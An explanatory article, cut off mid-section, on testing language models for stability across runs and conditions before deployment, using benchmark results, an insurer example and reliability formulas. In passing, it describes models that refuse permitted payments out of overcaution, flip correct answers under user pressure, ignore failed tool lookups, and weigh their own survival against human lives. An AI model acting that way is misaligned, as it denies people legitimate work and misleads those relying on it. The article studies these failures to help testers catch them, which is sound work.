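# Testing language models across tasks and conditions before release: stability classes and deployment-readiness reports

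## What does it mean to characterise a model before it is deployed?

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting it piece by piece. Companies use such models to answer customers, write software and do office work, and someone has to find out how a model behaves before it is deployed. The usual tool is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that yields one score. Characterisation is broader than this. It systematically describes how a model behaves on a stated set of tasks and under stated conditions, including different wordings, settings and surrounding software, and repetition of the same question.

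A result from November 2026 shows why one score is not enough. The ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games that come without instructions. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes the foundation's verified figures of 100.0% in one setup, at a cost of $4,100, and 70.3% in another, at $24,200. ARC Prize's results table lists only the 100.00%, without the setup.

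The two setups used different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* defines a harness as the software around a model that sets which tools the model can use and what information it keeps between requests. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report on the model's predecessor, describes both harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only its own notes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI built for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. The predecessor scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

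Memory probably accounts for much of this. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examined an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that the official harness of the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. It also dropped the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters, so the model repeatedly had to work out each game afresh. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in reporting the higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs of the later models support the same conclusion.

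Both scores are valid, but they measure different things. The Standard harness lets ARC Prize compare models from different companies on equal terms, while the adapter measures how well a model does with the equipment its maker designed for it. The choice between them can reverse a ranking. In the results table, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scores 100.00% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 97.72%. On the Standard harness, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports 81.2% for Claude and 70.3% for Astra.

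Conditions can also interact. ARC Prize ran the predecessor at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model works through a problem before it acts. On the Standard harness, the score ranged from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. With effort set to none, it was 35.2%, unexpectedly higher than at low effort. On the adapter, all six scores fell between 96.7% and 99.9%. A tester who varied effort only on the adapter would have concluded that it hardly affects the score.

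These percentages reflect how efficiently a model plays, so they are not shares of games solved. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the benchmark scores each level by dividing a human baseline number of actions by the model's number and squaring the result, with a ceiling of 1. If the human baseline is 10 actions and the model takes 100, the model gets 1%. A model that finished every level with about 19% more actions than the baseline would score roughly 70%. Anyone using a score therefore needs to know what it measures as well as the conditions that produced it.

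### Why the same question can get different answers

Even with the harness and every setting fixed, a model may answer the same question differently the next time because of how it produces text.

A model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function known as softmax turns those scores into probabilities. The software draws one token at random, weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and goes round again until the answer is complete. This is sampling. A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. If token *i* has score *zᵢ* and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

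*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*).

If two candidate tokens have scores of 2 and 1, the software picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at temperature 1 and 88% of the time at temperature 0.5. That share approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero. Each token depends on the ones before it, so a single draw near the start, such as "no" instead of "yes", can change the whole answer.

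A model can give different outputs for the same prompt even at temperature zero, where *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) calls the output deterministic "at least theoretically". Computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change a sum. On an ordinary computer, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out very slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains how this affects a model's output. Servers process requests in batches, and the shape of a batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. This shifts the last digits of the tokens' scores, and when two tokens are nearly tied, it can change which one scores highest.

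Rounding alone doesn't fully explain the variation, though. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), drawing on work at the company Thinking Machines Lab, points out that the computation can be perfectly repeatable for a given batch. But the other people's requests in the batch vary, and the user can neither see nor control them.

*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measured how much outputs varied when two small models received identical prompts at temperature zero. gpt-4o-mini produced distinct outputs in about 24% of runs and llama3.1-8b in about 9%. At temperature 0.7, almost every run produced a new text. Differently worded replies can still agree in substance, but correctness can vary too. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy on the same test suite varied by double-digit percentages across repeated runs at temperature zero.

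The same paper mentions that outputs may also change because a provider has put a new version of a model behind an unchanged name. From outside, this can look just like ordinary random variation. Users also cannot always set the temperature to zero. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that models that reason at length before answering do not offer the setting.

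### Who tests, and what they count

A developer builds and releases a model or an AI system, and a deployer uses it in its own service or process. OpenAI developed GPT-6.2 Astra; an insurer that uses it to check claims is a deployer. One company can be both, as OpenAI is when it runs ChatGPT. The law can place separate duties on each, and they know different things. A developer can test a model before anyone else has it, but cannot foresee every deployer's documents, instructions and tools. The insurer knows its own letters and staff, but usually cannot inspect the model's internals and may have no say over updates.

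Suppose the insurer wants the model to decide whether a claim letter comes with all the required documents. One letter with that question is a task. A condition is anything else about the test that the tester can vary, such as the wording of the question, the language, the tools, or the system prompt (the standing instructions the deployer places before every request). A run is one execution of one task under one condition. With 100 letters, four wordings and five runs of each combination, the insurer has 2,000 runs. Accuracy is the share of runs that meet the task's standard of success.

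Stability comes in two kinds. Run-to-run stability, which some papers call consistency, is how often the model gives the same result when the insurer repeats a letter under the same condition. Stability across conditions, which some papers call robustness, is how often the result stays the same when the insurer changes a condition that should not matter. A model can have one without the other. For example, it might pass the same letter five times out of five but reject it when a clerk rephrases the question.

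A model can have either kind of stability and still be wrong. If it wrongly passes the same incomplete letter every time, it is perfectly stable on that letter, so researchers have formulas for measuring stability separately from accuracy.

That definition covers only changes that "should not matter". Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a customer who writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". The request is the same, so the result should be too. But taking away a player's memory between moves makes the game harder, so a lower score is to be expected. The 30-point gap on ARC-AGI-3 is therefore poor evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra is unstable, though it is very good evidence that the model's score means little unless the harness is named.

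### Two models that are right 80% of the time

A single accuracy score doesn't show whether a model solves the same tasks on every run. In an invented example, models A and B each face 100 yes-or-no tasks. Model A always solves the same 80 and fails the other 20. Model B solves each task with probability 0.8, independently on each run. A scores 80 on every run and B averages 80, give or take about four, so one run of the benchmark isn't enough to tell them apart.

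If we pick a task at random and run it five times, the chance that all five runs succeed is 80% for A, because four tasks in five are ones it always solves. For B, the chance is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

| For a randomly chosen task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| One run succeeds | 80% | 80% |
| All five runs succeed | 80% | 33% |
| At least one of five runs succeeds | 80% | 99.97% |
| The majority answer of five runs is right | 80% | 94% |

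Whether A is the better model for the person who has to catch the errors depends on what that person knows and can do.

A fails on the same letters every time. If testing shows that all 20 failures are, for example, letters with handwritten attachments, the insurer can send every such letter to a clerk and let the model handle the rest. The clerk then catches every error by reviewing a fifth of the letters. This works only if somebody has found the pattern and next year's letters resemble the ones in the test. If the insurer doesn't know where A fails, A is the riskier of the two models. Asking it again doesn't expose the error, because it repeats the same wrong answer, and a reviewer may take the repetition for a sign of confidence.

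B's errors can occur on any letter, so a clerk who reviews a fixed fifth of the letters will catch only about a fifth of the mistakes. Repetition helps much more. The insurer can run each letter twice and send it to a clerk if the two answers differ, which will happen 32% of the time. Both answers will be wrong in only 4% of cases, so the error rate falls from 20% to 4%. This requires twice the computing, and the clerk must read about a third of the letters. Taking the majority answer from five runs gives 94% accuracy without a clerk.

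That remedy also only suits a model that just gives an opinion. Once a model has issued a refund or deleted a file, running it again and taking a majority vote does not undo the action. Rabanser and colleagues make a similar distinction. They say that an agent (a model that takes actions as well as writing text) that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant when a person checks its output, but still be unacceptable working alone.

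Higher accuracy narrows the gap between the two patterns. If both models were right 99% of the time, the chance of five successes would be 99% for A and 95% for B. In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that an agent working alone in a high-stakes setting would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before the pattern of its failures stopped mattering. This threshold is a judgement rather than a measurement, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach it.

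Real models are mixtures of A and B, and readers can rarely work out the mix from a single published number. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in a spreadsheet-analysis benchmark correctly on all five attempts. If Astra behaved like model A on that benchmark, its single-attempt accuracy would also be 62.5%. If it behaved like model B, its single-attempt accuracy would be about 91%, since 0.91 to the fifth power is roughly 0.625. An insurer would be buying a very different product in each case, but the all-five figure is consistent with both. Readers could tell which model Astra was closer to if its single-attempt accuracy were published alongside that figure.

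Pure A seems unlikely to be the more typical case. Rabanser and colleagues ran agents built on 15 models five times per task, at temperature zero where the model allowed it, and found that agents able to solve a task often failed in some of the five runs.

### Where the idea comes from

Engineers in dangerous industries distinguished average performance from dependability long before language models existed. Aviation regulators in the United States require flight-critical software to execute deterministically and set a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Nuclear regulators model thousands of ways in which a reactor can fail. Rabanser and colleagues drew on this tradition for their four-part scheme, which includes consistency and robustness. In machine learning, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019, short documents in which a developer states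 what a model is for and how its performance differs across groups of people and conditions. HELM, a Stanford project from 2022, tested dozens of language models on seven measures, including accuracy, robustness and calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

AI lacks the agreed terms that older industries have. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions and evidence from the exact configuration in use. On this view, changing the prompt, model or a tool means retesting the affected parts. They also list the lack of an agreed definition of failure among the field's main challenges. Rabanser and colleagues go further, writing that the industry lacks "even a good definition of reliability".

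Stability classes and deployment-readiness reports are two proposed tools meant to turn test results into something a deployer can act on. A stability class is a label assigned by a stated rule, based on how much a model's results vary. A deployment-readiness report describes what the testers tried, what they found, and for which uses and under which safeguards the evidence supports deployment. No agreed standard defines either one, so two careful testers could put the same model in different classes.

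## Which conditions should be varied, and how?

The insurer from the earlier example could change the wording of its question, the language of the letters, the model's standing instructions or its tools. For each change, it has to decide in advance whether and how the result should change. Often it should stay the same.

| Condition | What the tester changes | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | Nothing | Same result |
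| Wording | The phrasing of the question | Same result |
| Answer order and format | The order of the options, or the layout of the input or reply | Same choice |
| System prompt | One standing instruction at a time | Only the behaviour that the instruction covers changes |
| Length and load | The length of the documents, the number of rules | The model still finds the facts and obeys the rules |
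| Earlier conversation | The turns before the question | Same result, unless those turns contain relevant facts |
| Signs of who the user is | Hints of first language, education or income | Same substance, perhaps a different tone |
| Language | The language of the question or document | Same substance |
| Surrounding job | The kind of text the model is writing | Same facts, different style |
| Quantisation | The precision of the model's stored numbers | Same result |
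| Tools | Which tools work and what they return | The model notices a fault and reports it or works round it |

### Repeated runs

Repetition comes first because the other conditions are hard to interpret without it. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models ten times on eight multiple-choice tasks, with the temperature at zero and the random seed fixed. Both accuracy and individual answers varied between runs. With a few worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs on only half the college mathematics questions. Longer replies tended to vary more, so a tester should let the model write at the length it will use once deployed.

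This kind of variation is troubling in law. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, condensed 500 US appeals cases in which one judge had dissented into questions, and asked each model 20 times per case which party should win. At temperature zero, Claude 3.5 gave conflicting answers on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. These models are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to how current models behave.

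The percentages count a question as unstable if even one answer in 20 differed, and for GPT-4o and Gemini, the answers to many unstable questions were nearly unanimous. More runs would have found more unstable questions. Greater stability didn't come with greater accuracy, since Claude agreed with the real court 53% of the time and GPT-4o 54%. A legal expert who reviewed pairs of conflicting answers found no unsound analysis, because the models had only weighed the arguments differently. Virginia's Supreme Court once removed a judge for settling a custody case by tossing a coin, which suggests that leaving a legal outcome to chance can be unacceptable even if each single answer may be defensible.

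Reruns also provide the baseline for every other condition. Two runs of model B from the earlier example differ on 32% of the tasks with nothing changed, and the second run fails a fifth of the tasks solved in the first. A tester who had also reworded the questions between runs might well attribute these differences to the wording.

### Wording, answer order and format

*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) cites work by Sclar and colleagues in which trivial formatting changes, such as different spacing or capitalization, moved some models' accuracy by up to 76 points. Newer models are also affected. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes a test by Dong and colleagues that gave credit for a task only if the model solved several close variants of it. GPT-5, the most robust model, lost 18.3% of its original score, and the worst lost 61.8%. Some of that loss would occur even if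 wording had no effect, because a model that sometimes fails is more likely to fail at least once across several variants than on a single task.

The order of the options matters whenever a model chooses from a list. The standard precaution is to run each item in both orders, as *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) did with pairs of sentences. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between countries and found that about 80% of the choices stayed the same when the order was swapped. The other fifth changed with the order, so they showed no usable preference. When the two answers differ, a deployer can treat them as no answer and pass the case to a person.

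Format covers both the input and the output. Eliav presented the same invented facts as headed lists, plain text, prose and tables. With 128,000 tokens of material, one model's accuracy differed by 48 points between formats, and the best format for one model could be the worst for another.

When a test varies the output format, the tester's own software may be at fault for a low score. In *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues, 2026), models had to return programs inside JSON, a structured format that other software can read. The models often garbled the line breaks, and scores fell to nearly zero unless the scoring software repaired them. A tester should therefore record unreadable replies separately from wrong ones, although both are failures for a deployer whose system can't repair the line breaks.

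### The system prompt and the load of instructions

Changes to the system prompt should have an effect, so here an unchanged result can be a bad sign. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) used two versions of the system prompt to audit an agent that helped people reflect. The agent followed rules that a program could check by counting, such as length limits, but rules about manner, such as not being overly agreeable, had only a partial effect or none. One instruction appeared in only one version and made no difference. The insurer can run the same check by deleting each important instruction in turn. An instruction provides no protection if behaviour stays the same without it.

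Prompts also grow as staff add rules. Eliav gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, between 10 and 160 rules on matters such as word counts and required phrases. By 80 rules, almost no reply in any format obeyed all of them. At 160 rules, putting the rules in the system prompt rather than the user's message affected four of the five models, but the direction of the effect differed between models.

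But "all rules obeyed" is a strict measure. If a model obeys each rule 95% of the time, and its failures are independent, it will obey all 80 in only 1.7% of replies (0.95⁸⁰). At 99% per rule, the figure is 45%. The collapse at 80 rules could therefore occur even in a model that handles most individual rules well. Whether that is good enough depends on which rules it breaks.

Kutomanov measured load one rule at a time. The rules told GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, to replace particular words in a meaningless text, and a program checked every replacement. From 642,430 checks, Kutomanov estimated that the model could handle about 37 or 38 rules with 95% of the replacements correct, or 18 or 19 if every word needed replacing. Counting only the rules was misleading because accuracy also depended on the number of distinct words in the text. With eight rules, the model got about half the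 replacements right when the text had eight distinct words and nearly all of them right when it had 64.

The meaningless text is deliberate. Kutomanov argues that ordinary rules interfere with each other, since a length limit leaves less room for a list of required phrases. Adding rules then makes the task itself harder, and the experiment can't separate that effect from the model's limits. This is a fair objection to tests like Eliav's, but the test with meaningless text, though cleaner, is very different from office work. I would not apply either number to an insurer's prompt. The insurer should test the full prompt it plans to use, rather than a shortened one.

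Long documents cause a different kind of failure. In Eliav's second experiment, models answered questions about an invented world from up to 512,000 tokens of text. Recall stayed nearly perfect up to roughly 64,000 to 128,000 tokens and then fell sharply. The models never made up an absent fact in 5,760 attempts to get them to do so, but near their limits their refusal rates reached 79% to 90%. For the insurer, a refusal takes up a clerk's time, while an invented document could lead to a wrong payment, so the test should record refusals and inventions separately.

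### Earlier conversation and signs of who the user is

Most benchmarks ask a question with no earlier conversation, but customers chat first, push back and reveal things about themselves. *StabilityBench* (Kondrup, Yang and colleagues, 2026) turns single questions into short conversations to test how this affects nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini and Mistral families. One set of tests adds misleading hints: the user suggests a wrong answer, states a false fact, asks "Are you sure?" or brings up something related but useless. In another, a simulated user gives signs of their first language, education and insurance status, and is either assertive or apologetic.

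The degradation rate is the share of originally right answers that become wrong, and the flip rate is the share of all questions whose result changes in either direction. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, then gets 12 of those wrong and five others right. Its degradation rate is 12/80, or 15%, and its flip rate is 17%, although its accuracy has fallen by only seven points.

On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, irrelevant context was the most damaging hint, with a degradation rate of 27.2%. Simulated users produced rates above 17%. On StrongReject, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests, both hints and simulated users produced rates of up to 12.5%. All four hints considerably degraded performance on the two mathematics benchmarks, AIME and GSM8k. Flip rates were higher than degradation rates. The GPT-5 models did better than the Gemini models throughout. Mistral's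 largest model was less stable than its smaller ones.

These rates probably overstate the effect of the conversations. Kondrup and colleagues ran the models at temperature 0.7 and did not report how often results changed when a test was rerun unchanged, so some of the flips may be random variation. Adding a simulated user also makes the conversation longer, and they acknowledge that the length, the personal hints or both could be responsible. A control conversation of the same length without the hints would separate the two effects. For questions of fairness, the useful comparison is between different kinds of users, rather than between a user and a bare question.

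*AfriSyCo* (2026) more carefully separates the effect of mentioning a false answer from the effect of endorsing it. After a model correctly answered a question in an African language, the testers asked again in one of several ways. They might name no other answer, mention a false one but tell the model to ignore it, report the false answer as an earlier suggestion to verify, or present it as correct. If the model changes its answer even when told to ignore the false one, merely mentioning that answer is enough to sway it. If it changes only when the user endorses the false answer, the problem is more likely to be deference.

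An argument can sway a model more than an assertion can. *Who Flips?* gave seven models a coherent case for a wrong option after they had answered correctly. Between 17.5% and 97.3% of the answers flipped, depending on the model and setup. This matters to an insurer because claimants have a strong incentive to argue.

### Language and the surrounding job

A translated question should get the same substantive answer, but models differ in which languages they handle well. *PILAPS* (2026) tested eight models in two languages on understanding what speakers imply. The gap between a model's results in the two languages depended on where its developer came from, and this pattern held when the testers left out any single model. The prompting method had no overall effect. A ranking of models in one language is therefore weak evidence of their ranking in another, and averaging results across both languages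 can hide the weaker result.

The task a model is doing when it answers a question can matter as much as the question's language. Trhlik and colleagues had their five models compare 15 countries on six traits, some subjective, such as "better vibes", and some factual, such as life expectancy. The models made these comparisons either with no stated task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The researchers compared every pair of tasks for each model and trait, and found a statistically significant difference in 37% of cases. For one Llama model, they also tried a new wording and different temperatures. Wording made a significant difference in 10% of cases. Temperature did so in 5%, about what chance alone would produce.

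In a second experiment, the models weighed outcomes such as money, human lives and the model's own survival. Their broad ranking of these outcomes hardly changed between jobs, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. But the implied exchange rates did change, and for a typical pair of outcomes the largest rate across jobs was 2.47 times the smallest. A safety test that relies on such a rate needs to specify the job the model was doing.

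A side experiment in the same paper deserves less weight. Nine models wrote essays in the five settings, and software scored the texts for emotion and personality. Agreement between the settings on how to rank the models averaged 0.66, where 1 means an identical order, and 19.8% of the variance came from the interaction of model and setting. But the typical score was only 0.3 percentage points away from that of a reference text, so the rankings were unstable largely because the models' scores differed so little.

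### Compression and tools

Quantisation stores a model's learned numbers with fewer digits so the model needs less memory and costs less to run, and it should change nothing else. The tester runs the same tasks on the full and compressed versions and compares the results task by task, because average accuracy can hide changed answers. If compression breaks five answers in 100 and fixes five others, accuracy stays the same, but ten customers get a different decision. A deployer that buys access from a provider may not know which version it is getting, and can only repeat its tests at intervals.

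Testers can vary the tools by changing what the model can find out or do. A database might time out, return nothing or supply last month's records. The model should usually report the problem, and it is a serious failure to carry on as if the lookup had succeeded. Retrying can also be dangerous. If a payment goes through but the confirmation gets lost, a second attempt pays the customer twice. The tester should therefore inspect the final state of the accounts as well as the model's reply.

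Even a tool that works correctly may return a fact that triggers a rule stated elsewhere. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) builds office tasks in which, for example, a finance procedure requires two signatures and the payment tool shows that one is missing. The rule appears only in an internal document in one version, while the user states it directly in another. Everything else is identical, so a difference in behaviour shows the effect of where the rule appears. Another version has no rule, so the payment is fine and a model that refuses it is being too cautious.

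### When the answer should change

That last version catches a model that is stable only because it rejects every payment. A model can also be too stable, for example if it still calls a claim incomplete after the customer has sent the missing document.

The tester should write down the expected result for each condition before running the tests. A medical answer should change if the new turn mentions an allergy, but not if the patient apologises for asking. Insurance status is less clear, since it could reasonably affect advice on where to seek treatment but not the judgement that a symptom is urgent. A model asked "Are you sure?" may reasonably reconsider, and correcting a mistake is a good result. The flip rate counts that correction as instability, so the tester should report the degradation rate with it.

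Matters of taste may have no right answer to preserve. A different answer about life expectancy is a fault, but a livelier choice of country in a video script is not obviously one. If the testers cannot agree on what should happen, they can report the change but have no grounds for calling it an error.

### Did the rewording keep the meaning?

A small edit can change the task. "Does this letter include all the required documents?" and "Does this letter mention all the required documents?" can have different correct answers, because a letter can mention a form that the customer forgot to enclose.

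Kondrup and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o mini, judge whether each altered question preserved the original task. It approved 100% of the altered questions on HealthBench, 99% on GSM8k and 93% on AIME, but only 35% on StrongReject. The researchers attribute part of that low figure to the judge refusing to assess harmful requests. The StrongReject results are the least reliable in the study until someone checks those questions another way.

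Model judges make mistakes, so people who know the work should read at least a sample of the pairs, ideally without seeing the tested model's answers. They can answer both versions themselves and discard any pair where the correct answer differs. It also helps to run a control, as *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* did by removing the background that determined which sentence was better. Without that background, a model should do no better than chance. If it does better, the sentences themselves contain clues to the answer.

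### Grids and interactions

A grid is the natural layout, with tasks as rows, conditions as columns and several runs in each cell. Every task appears under every condition, so the tester compares conditions on the same tasks. It is best to run the conditions in mixed order over the same period and score them by the same rules. OpenAI warns in its August update on GPT-5.6 that older published scores are generally not directly comparable with new ones, because its graders, datasets and policies change.

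The cheap approach is to start from a baseline and change one condition at a time. This works if the effects simply add up. Jadhav and colleagues tested whether they do, by combining three output formats, three personas and three levels of urgency in all 27 ways. Five older OpenAI models each attempted 164 programming problems under every combination. The researchers measured the interaction as

*I* = *Y*(actual) − [*Y*(baseline) + Δ(format) + Δ(persona) + Δ(urgency)],

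where *Y* is the share of problems solved and each Δ is the effect of one change made alone. Suppose a model solves 90% at baseline, JSON costs one point, a persona costs nothing and urgency costs one point. The prediction for all three together is 88%. If the model actually solves 78%, the interaction is −10 points, and no single-change test would have revealed it.

The GPT-4o models lost 3 to 12 points more than predicted when changes were combined. The largest gap was 12.2 points, for GPT-4o mini with JSON, an expert persona and moderate urgency. The GPT-4.1 models were resistant to the effect, and o3-mini did better with structured output. The exact figures are uncertain, since each problem got only one reply per combination and 12.2 points is the most extreme of 40 results. The formula also does not separate effects that need all three changes from effects that need only two. Still,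 the consistent loss across one model family shows that single-change tests can miss a problem.

### When the full grid costs too much

Ten conditions with two settings each give 1,024 combinations. Testing every combination five times on each of 100 letters takes 512,000 runs, while changing one condition at a time from a baseline takes 5,500.

As a compromise, statisticians use a fractional design, which tests a balanced selection of the combinations. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) used one to study five changes to how models are built, training 16 of the 32 possible versions and repeating each. Testing fewer combinations makes some effects impossible to tell apart, a problem called aliasing. In the earlier example of JSON, a persona and urgency, suppose we test only the plain prompt and the three possible pairs. Urgency is then present in exactly the tests that include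 only one of the other two. If those tests go badly, urgency may be harmful, or JSON and the persona may each do damage only when the other is missing, and repeating the same four tests won't show which.

When there are many candidate changes, a tester can screen them first. *TCARD* (2026) offers designs for finding the few prompt components that matter while limiting how many appear together. Kondrup and colleagues propose a simpler method that applies one randomly chosen change to each question, which keeps the benchmark at its original size. With eight kinds of change and 100 questions, however, each kind is tested on only about a dozen questions, and no two are tested together. The method can therefore give an early warning of a problem, but it doesn't provide enough evidence to clear a model for release.

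Intended use should decide most of the remaining conditions to vary. The insurer controls the system prompt, tools and reply format, so it can test the configuration it will run. It does not control how customers write, so more of the testing budget should go to varying wording, language, document length and earlier conversation. The insurer can check past letters or logs of real conversations to see which of these variations occur together. For example, someone writing in a second language may also phrase things unusually and attach a long document, so the insurer should test those conditions together.

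Sampling combinations in proportion to their frequency gives a fair estimate of everyday performance, but it will miss almost all rare and costly cases, such as a payment tool failing halfway through a large claim. Those cases need their own tests, and the insurer should report the results separately so that they don't distort the average. When a condition varies by degree, as document length does, it makes sense to test the ordinary level and the worst level the service will accept.

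Test results apply only to the conditions tested. *AfriSyCo* repeated its main comparison with three wordings chosen in advance, and cautions that the resulting uncertainty estimate does not cover every wording a user might try. Similarly, an insurer that has tested letters only in English and Spanish has no evidence yet about letters in Polish.

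## How can stability be measured separately from accuracy?

Once the insurer has run its tests, it must summarize thousands of passes and failures in a few numbers. Rabanser and colleagues offer the fullest set of formulas for this. Their paper, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes twelve metrics in four groups: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Every metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The main measure of run-to-run stability is arithmetically tied to raw accuracy, although the paper describes the metrics as independent of it.

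### Does the same task get the same result?

That measure is outcome consistency. The tester runs each task several times and works out its success rate *p*, the share of runs that succeed. The task scores (2*p* − 1)², and the model's score is the average over all *T* tasks:

*C*(outcome) = (1/*T*) Σₜ (2*pₜ* − 1)².

A task that always succeeds or always fails has a stability score of 1, and a task that succeeds half the time scores 0. The formula comes from the variance of a pass/fail result, *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of success. This variance is never more than 0.25, and dividing it by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2*p* − 1)². The score also equals twice the probability that two runs agree, minus 1, so two runs of a task that scores 0 still agree half the time.

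Models A and B from the earlier example both have 80% accuracy. Each of A's tasks has a success rate of either 1 or 0, so A scores 1.00. Each of B's tasks has a success rate of 0.8, so B scores 0.6², or 0.36, though its estimated score would average about 0.49 with only five runs per task. Scores fall steeply near the top of the scale. One failure in five runs lowers a task's score from 1 to 0.36, and a second lowers it to 0.04.

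This formula replaced a faulty one. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the website that accompanies the paper, the first version divided each task's variance by the largest variance possible at that task's success rate. But the variance of a pass/fail task depends only on its success rate, so the division gave the same number for every task with mixed results. A mistake in estimating the variance pushed that number above 1, and the software clipped the score to 0. A task that failed once in five runs therefore scored as badly as one that failed half the time. Four readers independently spotted the error. The corrected version divides every task's variance by 0.25, which gives a smooth scale but drops the adjustment for accuracy that the first version attempted. A sentence in the paper's appendix still describes the old adjustment.

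An older measure gives no credit for reliable failure. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced pass^k, the probability that all *k* runs of a task succeed, averaged over tasks. For five runs, this is the 80% for A and 33% for B in the earlier table. If a tester has *n* runs of a task and *c* of them succeeded, the estimate is

C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. With eight successes in ten runs, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five contain no failure, so the estimate is 22%. The similar-looking pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds. It goes up as *k* grows, while pass^k goes down.

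Pass^k is useful to a buyer who needs correct results every time, but it doesn't isolate stability. It can never exceed accuracy, so a model can raise it just by solving more tasks.

### Actions and cost

Two runs of an agent can reach the same result by different routes. Suppose the insurer's agent opens a letter, looks up the policy, checks the attachments and replies. On the next run, it checks the attachments before it looks up the policy. Rabanser and colleagues use one metric for the mix of actions and another for their order.

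For the mix, the tester works out what share of each run's actions belongs to each type, and compares the shares for every pair of runs using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ KL(*P*‖*M*) + ½ KL(*Q*‖*M*), with *M* = (*P* + *Q*)/2.

*P* and *Q* are the two sets of shares, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of proportions differs from another. The score is 1 minus the average divergence. The insurer's two runs contain the same actions in the same proportions, so their score is 1.

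To score how stable the order of actions is, the tester counts the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one list of actions into the other, then divides by the length of the longer list. The score is 1 minus the average of this figure. Turning the insurer's first list into its second takes two substitutions in four actions, so the score is 0.5.

The two scores can differ a lot. Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, gave coding agents their bug reports through a separate issue-tracking tool instead of in the prompt. An agent built on the model Kimi-K2 scored 0.931 for its mix of actions but 0.549 for their order, and it solved about a quarter of the tasks. Many jobs allow several sensible sequences, so a low order score isn't a fault in itself. Rabanser and colleagues suggest leaving the action metrics out where variety is welcome.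 These metrics matter more where an auditor has to follow what the agent did.

Lists of actions can also be too coarse. Raj and colleagues found runs that called the same tool with the same arguments but differed in whether they filled in an optional setting. Similarly, if the insurer's log records only "issue refund", a $50 refund and a $5,000 refund look identical.

The metric for cost uses the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The tester averages it over resources such as money, time and calls to tools, and takes

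*C*(resource) = exp(−average coefficient of variation).

If four runs cost $1 each and a fifth costs $6, the mean and standard deviation are both $2, so the coefficient of variation is 1 and the score is 0.37. Under the rule in the paper's appendix, only successful runs count towards this score, whereas under the rule in Princeton's *Methodology*, an earlier web page, all runs do. Anyone comparing published cost scores should check which rule the tester used.

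### The robustness ratio

For stability across conditions, Rabanser and colleagues compare two accuracies:

*R* = min(accuracy under the changed condition / accuracy at baseline, 1).

Stability can be measured by dividing a model's accuracy under changed conditions by its original accuracy, so a model that falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.75. Researchers calculated this ratio for three kinds of change. They made tools fail with a probability of 20%, altered the format of data and tool interfaces, and gave each task five paraphrased instructions.

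The cap at 1 keeps the score on the common scale, but it discards information. If a paraphrase raises accuracy from 80% to 95%, the model gets a perfect robustness score even though the wording affected its accuracy. The ratio is also uninformative for very weak models. A model that guesses among four options will get about 25% under any wording, so its ratio will be close to 1.

### Does the model's confidence mean anything?

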